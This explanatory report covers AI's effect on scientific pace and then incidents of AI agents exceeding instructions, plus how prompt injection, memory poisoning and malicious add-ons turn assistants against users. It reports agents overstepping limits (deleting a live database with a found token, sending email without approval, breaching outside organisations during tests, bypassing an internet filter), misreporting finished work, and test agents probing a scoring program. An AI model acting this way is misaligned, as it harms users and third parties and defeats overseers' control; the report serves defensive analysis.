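The strongest result so far came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Independent mathematicians also ran the code through several different checkers, so a bug in one is unlikely to have hidden a mistake.

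How much time AI saved is less certain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If his proof is correct, Claude may have brought the answer forward by months rather than decades. Even so, a computer confirmed Alpöge's proof within a day, while human readers could easily need a year or more to check Masullo's 900 pages.

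### Fast hypotheses and slow cures

A mathematician can go straight from an idea to a proof, but most other scientists have to grow, build or measure something first. Suppose AI affects a share p of the time that a project takes, and makes that part s times faster. The new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − p) + p/s

If reading, coding and writing take up 40% of a project and AI makes them ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 times as long as before, a speed-up of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law. The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Even if AI did the reading, coding and writing instantly, the project would still take 60% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.7.

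Testing in people is the slow part of drug development. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, a process that often takes several years. Trials in people began around the start of 2022, and the results of phase 2a, an early test of whether a drug works in patients, appeared in June 2025. By then, human testing had taken about twice as long as the design work, and the largest trials were still to come.

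Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They mainly wanted to check safety, but they also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out, which usually declines as the disease gets worse. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

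This is encouraging, but the first of those groups had only 18 patients and the second had 17. The plausible ranges for the average change overlap, running from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres on the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 on the placebo. A drug at this stage still needs larger and longer trials before regulators can judge whether it helps. Using AI to design molecules faster doesn't make those trials much shorter, because a year-long trial still requires following patients for a year.

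AI may also shorten the experiments, and it has already replaced some of them. Biologists used to determine the shape of a protein by slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, now predicts many of these shapes (Jedlička, 2026, *Quo Vadis?*). Robots that run overnight could save more time. The table shows what happens to the project above if the other 60% of the work also becomes faster.

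| What AI changes | Time the project takes | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes 40% of the work ten times faster | 64% | 1.6 |
| Does that 40% instantly | 60% | 1.7 |
| Makes the 40% ten times faster and shortens the rest by a quarter | 49% | 2.0 |
| Makes the 40% ten times faster and halves the rest | 34% | 2.9 |

Cutting the experiments by a quarter therefore helps more than making the paperwork instantaneous. How much AI can cut them probably varies a lot between fields. A chemist may be able to replace a hundred reactions with a simulation and three reactions. A doctor testing whether a drug slows a disease over five years has fewer options, although an early blood marker that reliably predicts the outcome could sometimes shorten the wait.

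The formula also treats the project as a fixed list of steps, but much of the time in research is spent on ideas that fail. Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials has reached the market. If AI picked better candidates and raised this to one in five, companies would need half as many attempts for each successful drug, even if every trial took as long as before. This is arguably the best reason to expect faster cures from systems like Co-Scientist, but it depends on the hypotheses being better. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year gains very little from receiving a thousand instead of a hundred, unless the ten it chooses are more likely to be right.

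### Science as a whole

Scientists have taken up AI quickly. Jedlička cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. He also cites an estimate that by September 2024 AI had helped to write up to 22% of computer science papers and around 9% of mathematics papers. These figures measure use, and a field could use AI heavily without making discoveries any faster.

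Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for AI's effects on scientists' output in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI in the research, and compared its decisions with those of human experts. They then compared the careers of scientists who used AI with those of scientists who did not.

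Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But these scientists chose to use AI, and they may already have had more money, larger teams or more ambition, so the study doesn't show that adopting AI would triple a scientist's output. Papers are also a poor measure of progress, since three papers may report what one would have covered before. The data go back decades, so much of the AI in them is specialised software that sorts images or predicts measurements, rather than agents like Kosmos.

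The researchers measured the spread of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Research that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than research that did not. There was also 22% less engagement between scientists, which they measured from how papers that cite the same work cite each other. They attribute this to AI drawing people towards questions that already have plenty of data. AI could then speed up work on established problems while fewer people start new ones. A 4.63% reduction is small, and some concentration is harmless if the crowded topics are the important ones. It would matter more if it kept growing, because new questions need people to work on them before there is any data.

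A better-designed study would follow scientists who received AI at random, and for a few months economists thought they had one. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. Teams had supposedly received the tool in random order. The paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patent applications and 17% more new product prototypes. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly, and newspapers covered it widely.

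In early 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper, and Acemoglu and Autor took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from public discussion and said that the paper's author was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the findings of its review, so outsiders can't tell which numbers, if any, had a basis in fact, and it is safest to use none of them.

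The paper is no longer evidence for either the gains from AI or the bottleneck, though both may well be real. It had appeared to follow AI's effect from ideas to products at a real company, with a fair comparison group. The drop from 44% more materials to 17% more prototypes had looked like the result of later steps limiting the gains from the first.

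## What damage have AI agents done by exceeding their instructions?

Agents have deleted data, sent messages and bought things against their users' wishes. Several agents have also broken into outside organisations' computers while AI companies were testing them. Most of the known damage to users was small or repairable. The incidents don't show how often agents go wrong.

### Instructions that an agent lost or misread

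In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant on the user's own computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut the program down. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes her screenshots, which show her repeatedly telling the agent to stop.

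Yue had used the same request on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She thinks her real inbox was so large that it filled the context window and triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier conversation to make room for more. Her instruction came before hundreds of emails, so it was in the compressed part. If the shorter version kept the job of sorting the inbox but dropped the condition to ask first, the model would have been working from only a request to clear out some email.

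This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. Before the incident, Yue had removed the lines she could find in the agent's settings that told it to be proactive, but she said she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why her later orders to stop had no effect. When she asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated it. But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given that reply even if the original instruction had been lost.

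*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of OpenClaw that affect what survives compaction. Before compaction, the software prompts the model to save important information to a file, so the model selects what to keep. OpenClaw also inserts files of standing instructions into the context window at every turn. A rule in one of those files should survive compaction, although the agent can edit the files.

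Other agents have misread instructions they were given. Shane Mac, the head of a start-up, had given an agent called Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts, and used a separate agent for work. An employee then told him that his account balances and the costs of a house project had appeared in the company's internal Slack chat. Mac later wrote that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving his money, but the agent could still show his balances to other people.

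In the same article, Shalini Dinesh describes asking Muse to organise her son's birthday party at a paintball venue. It sent the parents a release form and found restaurants that could cater for the guests' allergies. It then merged two invited children with the same first name and listed only one of them as coming. She caught the mistake by checking the list herself.

### More access than the task needed

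On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was supposed to do routine work in a test environment but ran into a mismatched credential, ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports. To get past this, it took a token (in effect, a password for programs) that it had found on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The volume held the live data, and the backups appeared to be deleted with it.

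PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. He said in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the company's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars.

The agent was wrong about what it was deleting, and the token made that mistake much more damaging. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, or one environment within it, but this one covered everything in the account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab concedes that the company's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a volume deletion also applied to deletions made through its website but not to those sent by a program, so this one took effect immediately.

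Railway recovered the data. On 1 May it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it would also keep a volume for 48 hours after a program deletes it. It now delays the deletion of backups as well. PocketOS could not have counted on recovery, though. Before the change, a Railway employee told a customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. That customer had lost a volume on 13 April, possibly without an agent being involved, since a faulty script can send the same command.

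Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. As with the reply to Yue, this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. The record of the agent's actions is better evidence. The agent met an obstacle, found a credential that nobody had given it for this task, and used it.

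In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported a similar pattern in November. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. The article is tagged with a security company's product, so the story may come from a firm that sells protection against such leaks. In both cases the agent couldn't finish the task in the intended way and tried another, and an agent with more access has more such alternatives.

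A new permission can also turn a harmless fault into one that affects other people. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After he connected it to his phone's messages, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

Users of the newer consumer assistants may not know how much access they have given. In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she did not recall connecting. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that a colleague found Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android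 phones. Reuters reproduced the problem with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit. A Meta spokesperson said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, which seems to contradict the finding that this permission is on by default.

The assistant's account of its own access can also be unreliable. Muse unexpectedly offered to research a column for Jason Aten, a technology writer, based on a private text conversation. He remembered refusing it access to his messages. When he asked, Muse replied that it had seen only notifications. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Aten then found that a feature that copies messages to Meta's servers was active on his device.

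Other Meta employees received bank balances that were not theirs, or messages about childcare they had not requested. Some feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts. Meta called the cases isolated and said many were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the details. The difference matters because showing someone another user's real bank balance would be a data breach rather than a nuisance. Meta could check whether the balances appear in other users' data, but outsiders can't.

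An assistant can still have access to old data after a user disconnects it. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Instinct, an assistant made by the start-up Spear Street Technology, kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its permission. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* instead reports that a user received a summary of his emails hours after disconnecting his Google account, and that the assistant told him it had stored the messages for later searches. The company's terms allow it to keep using data it has already indexed. If Libero Quotidiano's report is right, Instinct was probably reading its own copies rather than the inbox, and changing a Google password would not have helped.

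### Actions without approval

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was harmless, but she disconnected the assistant from her mail because she no longer trusted it. Spear Street said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*.

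Annica Benning, another Instinct user, had returned a swimsuit and asked for alternatives. The assistant sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it but received a purchase confirmation anyway. She told Mint that the approval step applied to credit cards, and this purchase used store credit. Instinct also booked a restaurant for an evening when it had information that she was busy. The restaurant agreed to waive its no-show fee of $50 a head.

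In the weeks before Muse appeared, Meta's employees logged several such cases while testing Hatch, a personal agent the company planned to release. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, Hatch sent an email despite an instruction to get approval first, changed the password on a health-tracking account, and moved travel points to a hotel company's scheme instead of booking a room.

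Hatch's email is the clearest breach of a known limit among these cases, because somebody had stated the limit. But to call the breach deliberate, an investigator would need to establish that the instruction was still in the context window when Hatch sent the email, and that the model had not misread it. News reports seldom give enough detail to establish either point. For example, someone who saw only Yue's instruction and her emptied inbox would have thought her agent was defying her.

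The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer request might have kept Mac's balances out of the company chat, but it would have done little to help PocketOS, where nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### False reports of finished work

Users can repair some of this damage if they learn about it quickly, but an agent may tell them that everything went well. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make the agents fail. Each agent ran on its own isolated cloud computer, had an email account and files for long-term memory, and could run almost any command. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

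The study describes eleven cases. In one, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After she pressed it further and it asked her to confirm, Ash wiped its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. But it had deleted only what was on its own machine, and the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

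In another case, a researcher asked Ash to update a file and watch it for changes. Ash started two programs that would run forever, then announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly described the waste of resources but left both programs running. A researcher also set Ash and a second agent to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The owner pays for these tokens, though probably very little, and nothing in the setup would have ended the exchange.

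After a researcher complained about privacy, Ash also told them it had deleted the record of their name. It had removed the name from its memory files, but a second researcher noticed that the name was still in the current conversation.

These reports were wrong in the same way. In the email and privacy cases, the agent ran a real command, then described what the command was supposed to do rather than what it had done. To find the error, a person had to check the result directly, for example by opening the mailbox on the provider's website. If a user asks the agent for a second summary, it may repeat the mistake.

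The researchers were trying to cause failures, and OpenClaw was an early product with many bugs. People had started most of the actions, and when the researchers told agents to work independently, the agents usually asked for more instructions instead. Agents also resisted some attempts, for example by refusing to help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. Many of the other cases involved strangers who talked an agent into giving them its owner's information.

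### Break-ins during tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack, because that skill could help criminals. Agents are supposed to attack in these tests, so testers have to make sure the agents can reach only mock targets.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking part in such a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August report on the incident.

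METR, which investigated independently, also reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent that knows how a program awards points may be able to raise its score without doing the task as intended. A vague request doesn't explain this behavior well, because the agents were pursuing the test's own score by means the test did not allow. About 500 agents did not take part, so the setup did not make the attack inevitable.

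Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on a public Python software library, and the package ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic said it had misconfigured the tests. An agent in a badly configured test may attack a real company while roughly following its instructions, in which case the error lies mostly with the people who set up the test. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

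An agent can get past a barrier even when the barrier works as designed. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

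The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied this behaviour entirely in simulation. It gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task with a stated scope and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside that scope by tampering with software the targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, The Next Web reported in September. These rates don't show whether the newer model is more inclined to leave the scope or simply better at completing such attacks.

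### Why nobody knows the rate

AISI could calculate a percentage because it counted every run. For agents in ordinary use, the public record consists mostly of the cases that went wrong. A rate needs both numbers in this fraction:

damaging actions ÷ all actions

The available figures don't reliably show how often AI agents cause damage. Muse's download count doesn't show how much people use it. The makers of Instinct have not said how many users it has, according to Libero Quotidiano. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, puts the value of its transactions near $1 billion a year but doesn't explain how he calculated this. Benning's estimate that Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time is one person's impression, and the other 10% probably includes minor glitches as well as damage.

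The top number is incomplete too, because people report only some of the damage:

known reports = all actions × damage rate × share of damage that someone reports

The number of complaints isn't enough to work out how often an assistant does damage, because the rate also depends on what share of damaging actions people notice and report. Suppose an assistant takes 20 actions a day for each of 1,000 employees over 60 days, or 1.2 million actions in total, and the employees post 24 complaints about damage. If they reported every damaging action, the rate is 1 in 50,000. If they noticed and reported only one in a hundred, it is 1 in 500.

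Even a very low rate of damaging actions could matter. If an assistant sends a message, makes a purchase or otherwise changes something 20 times a day, it takes 7,300 such actions a year. The expected number of damaging actions a year is 7,300 multiplied by the chance that any one of them does damage.

| Chance that an action does damage | Expected per user per year | Expected per year among 10 million users |
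| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | 73 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.073 | 730,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00073 | 7,300 |

These numbers are made up. In the middle row, the average user would go about 14 years before a damaging action and could honestly recommend the product to friends, even though there would be 2,000 such actions a day across all users. A few dozen news stories would be consistent with any of the rows.

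The table also doesn't separate damage by severity, although a lost database is much more serious than an unwanted swimsuit. It gives only averages, which can hide clusters of incidents. If a faulty update makes every copy of an assistant commit the same error, many users could be harmed on one day after months without trouble.

Showing that an agent rarely does damage takes a lot of testing. If actions are independent and none of n test actions does damage, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of damaging actions is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 actions with no damage. This estimate applies to real use only if the test resembles it. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but if her explanation is right, that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so even years of further testing on it would not have revealed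 the failure that followed.

### Asking first and making actions reversible

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask the user before it acts, and this works better when the scaffolding enforces the rule. Yue typed her rule into the conversation, where the model could lose or ignore it. If the scaffolding requires the user's approval instead, the agent can't delete email without it, even if the model loses the rule.

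The scaffolding must also check the right actions. Instinct's approval step for card payments did not cover store credit, and PocketOS's staff could have undone a deletion made on the website, but not one made by a command sent another way. A rule that covers every way of spending money or deleting data is safer than one that covers only the usual way. Crane blamed Railway partly for not asking for confirmation, but if Railway had sent that request to the agent, the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself, so such requests need to go to a person.

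People also have limited patience for such questions. At 20 approvals a day and 15 seconds each, a user would spend 30 hours a year approving things. Someone who sees the same button that often is likely to stop reading it. Even careful approval depends on the information provided with the request, and the researcher who approved Ash's reset did not own the mailbox. An assistant should therefore ask mainly about actions that are hard to undo, and ask the person who would bear the loss.

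Developers can also make more actions easy to undo. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deletions. Abdelwahab describes a related feature that collects proposed changes to a project and applies them only after someone has reviewed the list. An email program could similarly hold an assistant's messages for ten minutes before sending them. A delay is less useful for a leak, because Mac could delete the post about his bank balances but his employees would still remember it.

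An undo window helps only if someone notices the damage before the window closes. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers needed their data. A company might not look at a deleted archive of old contracts for months, and a false report that the agent had only tidied up some test files would delay the discovery further. The agent must also be unable to make the deletion permanent during the window. If the same token can delete a volume and cancel the 48-hour delay, an agent trying to free up storage might do both.

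Narrower access limits the damage when other measures fail. With a token that worked only in PocketOS's test environment, the deletion would have been a minor annoyance. However, someone has to choose the permissions for each task, and an assistant without calendar access can't move a meeting.

None of this protects people who never agreed to use the agent. Hugging Face could not approve the actions of OpenAI's agents beforehand and had no button to undo them. Its safety depended on OpenAI keeping the agents away from real targets and noticing when they got out.

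## How can an assistant's access be turned against its user?

An outsider can sometimes steer an assistant without a password by putting instructions in an email, web page or document that the assistant will read. Researchers have repeatedly shown that this works, but there is much less public evidence of it being used to steal from ordinary users. Information can also leak without an attacker, because assistants and the companies behind them keep copies of what the assistants read.

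### Instructions and data in one stream

Many older programs keep commands apart from data. When a shop's website looks up a customer in a database, a careful programmer sends the command and the customer's name separately, so the database won't run the name as a command even if the customer typed one. Language models lack this separation, as Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*. The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model generates its next words from the whole sequence.

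Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to obey the user rather than the emails it reads. But the model learns from examples to follow these labels, and nothing in the software forces it to. It also can't ignore every instruction in an email. If the user writes, "Do what my landlord asks in his last message", the landlord's instructions are the task. The same sentence could be a reasonable request in one email and an attack in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants.

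This makes prompt injection harder to fix than an ordinary bug. The person who plants the text might be a thief looking for passwords or a seller who wants the assistant to choose their product.

### Three conditions for a theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, argues that an attacker can steal data this way only if an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

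Suppose Nora keeps her grandmother's secret soup recipe in her notes and asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One email, from a stranger, asks for the recipe. If the assistant mistakes this for a request from Nora, it can look up the recipe and send it to the stranger. The leak requires three conditions: the assistant can read Nora's private notes, it reads text from strangers, and it can send messages. Removing any one of them prevents the leak.

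| What Nora takes away | Why the recipe stays private | What she gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to her notes | The assistant has no recipe to send | Help with anything that depends on her notes |
| Mail from strangers | The request never reaches the model | Summaries of most new mail |
| Every way to send data out | The assistant can show the recipe only to Nora | Replies, bookings and orders |

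Each of these defenses works even if the stranger's email completely fools the model. They are hard to apply, though, because a mailbox alone meets all three conditions. It holds private messages, receives mail from anyone and can send mail. An assistant can also send data out in many other ways. Filling in a form or opening a web page, for example, passes information to whoever runs the site.

The rule covers only theft. An assistant that can't send anything could still delete Nora's notes because an email told it to.

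### Poisoned memory

An assistant with long-term memory can meet the three conditions on different days. It might read a stranger's email on Monday, save something from it, and use that when it handles private documents on Friday.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on five agents and four language models. They assumed an office assistant that watches its user's inbox and saves information from incoming mail. The attacker can send email but has no access to the assistant, its memory or the user's account. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker, even if the user has since deleted the original email.

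The agents stored about 98% of the planted items, and about 60% later came back and affected what the agents did. These were laboratory tests, so they don't show how often the memory of a real user's assistant gets poisoned.

The false address contains no instruction to the assistant, so teaching a model to ignore strangers' instructions might not stop this attack. People fall for the same trick, although a careful person might phone the colleague before sending anything confidential. Torres and colleagues tried stricter rules for what the agent may save and a check on each memory before the agent uses it. They report that these defences greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

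### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend many assistants with add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. A skill contains instructions for a particular job, such as filing expenses, and may include code. Once the user installs a skill, the agent treats the skill's instructions as part of its own, and any code may run with the agent's permissions. A malicious skill can therefore avoid the model's defenses against instructions from untrusted sources.

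Ying and colleagues say that attackers have uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Some contained hidden instructions, and others contained ordinary malware that added users' devices to botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They also say the marketplace published skills without rigorously checking their code or verifying who had signed it.

### OpenClaw's security record

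OpenClaw is a useful case because its code is public and it can access so much. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, launched it in late 2025, and by the end of February 2026 more than 200,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it can connect to WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other messaging services, read files, and use a browser where the user may already be logged in. It also keeps records of past sessions. Ying and colleagues report that on some devices it can use the camera, record the screen and run system commands.

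Some of OpenClaw's flaws had little to do with language models. In one, clicking a malicious link could give an attacker the token that controlled the assistant, which let the attacker run commands on the user's computer.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied security concerns that users and developers had reported. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to narrow them to 1,218 candidates. Human reviewers kept the 162 that described concrete security concerns. They also kept 180 of 358 security-related issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page, 43 of which were still open. The researchers matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types.

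| Kind of weakness | Share of instances | What people reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access beyond what the user intended | 35.3% | The assistant sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 18.4% | Badly configured installations leaked chats and keys |
| Untrusted text or other input | 16.7% | An email or web page could make the agent run commands |
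| Unsafe code, including add-ons | 11.7% | An add-on collected developers' passwords |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 6.7% | OpenClaw kept logins in ordinary text files |
| Open network connections | 4.2% | Outsiders could reach the assistant from the internet |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 3.5% | A loop used about 2 million tokens in six hours while the user slept |
| Missing logs, alerts or safeguards | 3.5% | Users could not find out what the agent had done |

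Access problems appeared twice as often as the whole category that includes prompt injection, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. The two problems also make each other worse, because an email that fools an agent does more damage when the agent has access to everything.

These figures cover reported weaknesses, and the researchers did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. Reddit posts averaged about two instances each (329/162) and GitHub issues about one (192/180), so the shares give more weight to Reddit users' concerns. The study can't show what fraction of OpenClaw users lost anything.

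The Reddit comments contained 543 suggestions for avoiding these problems. The most common was restricting the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%), monitoring it (14%) and being careful with add-ons (12%). Protecting passwords, requiring human approval and closing off network access each made up about 10%. The researchers didn't test the suggestions, so their popularity doesn't show how well they work. Akhond and colleagues argue that developers should build in such protections because so many users had to work them out themselves.

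### Demonstrated attacks and documented thefts

A demonstration shows that an attack can work against a particular system. Documenting a theft requires evidence that an attacker took a real person's data through the assistant, which the Reddit reports rarely contain. The poisoned skills on ClawHub are stronger evidence of real attacks, but Ying and colleagues don't say how many people lost data to them.

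Researchers have demonstrated such attacks many times, including some against commercial products. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents 11 case studies of real attacks on agent systems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised break-ins that IBM's researchers carried out in 2025. The owners of both products had stricter review processes than a typical open-source project, but the team found similar weaknesses.

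One company's AI assistant helped programmers fix reported bugs. Anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it, and the assistant would read them when the project's owner asked it to look at the bug. Researchers used this to influence the assistant's proposed fixes and eventually to run their own code on the company's servers, where they could reach copies of other customers' projects. They reported this to the company, and there is no suggestion that they took customers' data.

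In developers' tests, how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the task and the number of attempts. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in the system card released with the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, about 18% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in about 79% of cases, or 57% with the safeguards on. In a coding environment, the attacker never succeeded in 200 attempts. Anthropic has released several models since, and their rates may be quite different.

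Repeated attempts matter even when a single one will probably fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. With a 0.1% success rate, it would still be about 18%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If they had been in Anthropic's test, an 18% success rate per attempt would have made success within 200 attempts almost certain, but the actual figure was 79%. Some targets evidently resisted everything the attacker tried, so the formula can overstate the danger to a well-protected user.

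However, an attacker doesn't have to make all 200 attempts on the same person. They could send one message to each of 10,000 assistants, and at a 1% success rate they would expect to fool 100 of them. They might also practise first. The bug-fixing assistant, for example, was open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an attacker could have refined the attack on their own project before trying it on someone else's.

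### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions by showing it many examples and rewarding it for ignoring them. This adds little work for the user, but the model may become too suspicious and ignore a reasonable request from the user's landlord. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that hardening a single model is useful but often insufficient, and that the whole system around it should be secured.

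A filter is a separate program that looks for suspicious text before the model reads it, or for suspicious commands before the scaffolding carries them out. The bug-fixing assistant had a list of approved commands, but some of them could do more than its developers had realised. A stricter filter blocks more legitimate work. If one email in 100,000 is an attack and a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless emails, it will stop about 1,000 harmless emails for every attack, and users may well start to ignore its warnings.

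**Isolation.** The agent can run on a separate computer with its own accounts and no access to anything else. One Reddit user recommended giving a programming agent a token that lets it propose changes to code but not make them. Isolation limits the damage from any kind of attack, but it also keeps the agent from helping with anything it can't access. It also has to be complete. In the second product the IBM team tested, which let customers build their own agents, files persisted between sessions, so one customer could have seen another's files.

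Someone also has to decide what each agent can access. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), about a standard for connecting models to tools, argues that writing these rules by hand for every agent, tool and user becomes impractical. It suggests that software could propose rules based on what agents normally do. Such rules would probably work well for routine tasks but could block legitimate requests that are unusual, such as a user's first request to book a flight.

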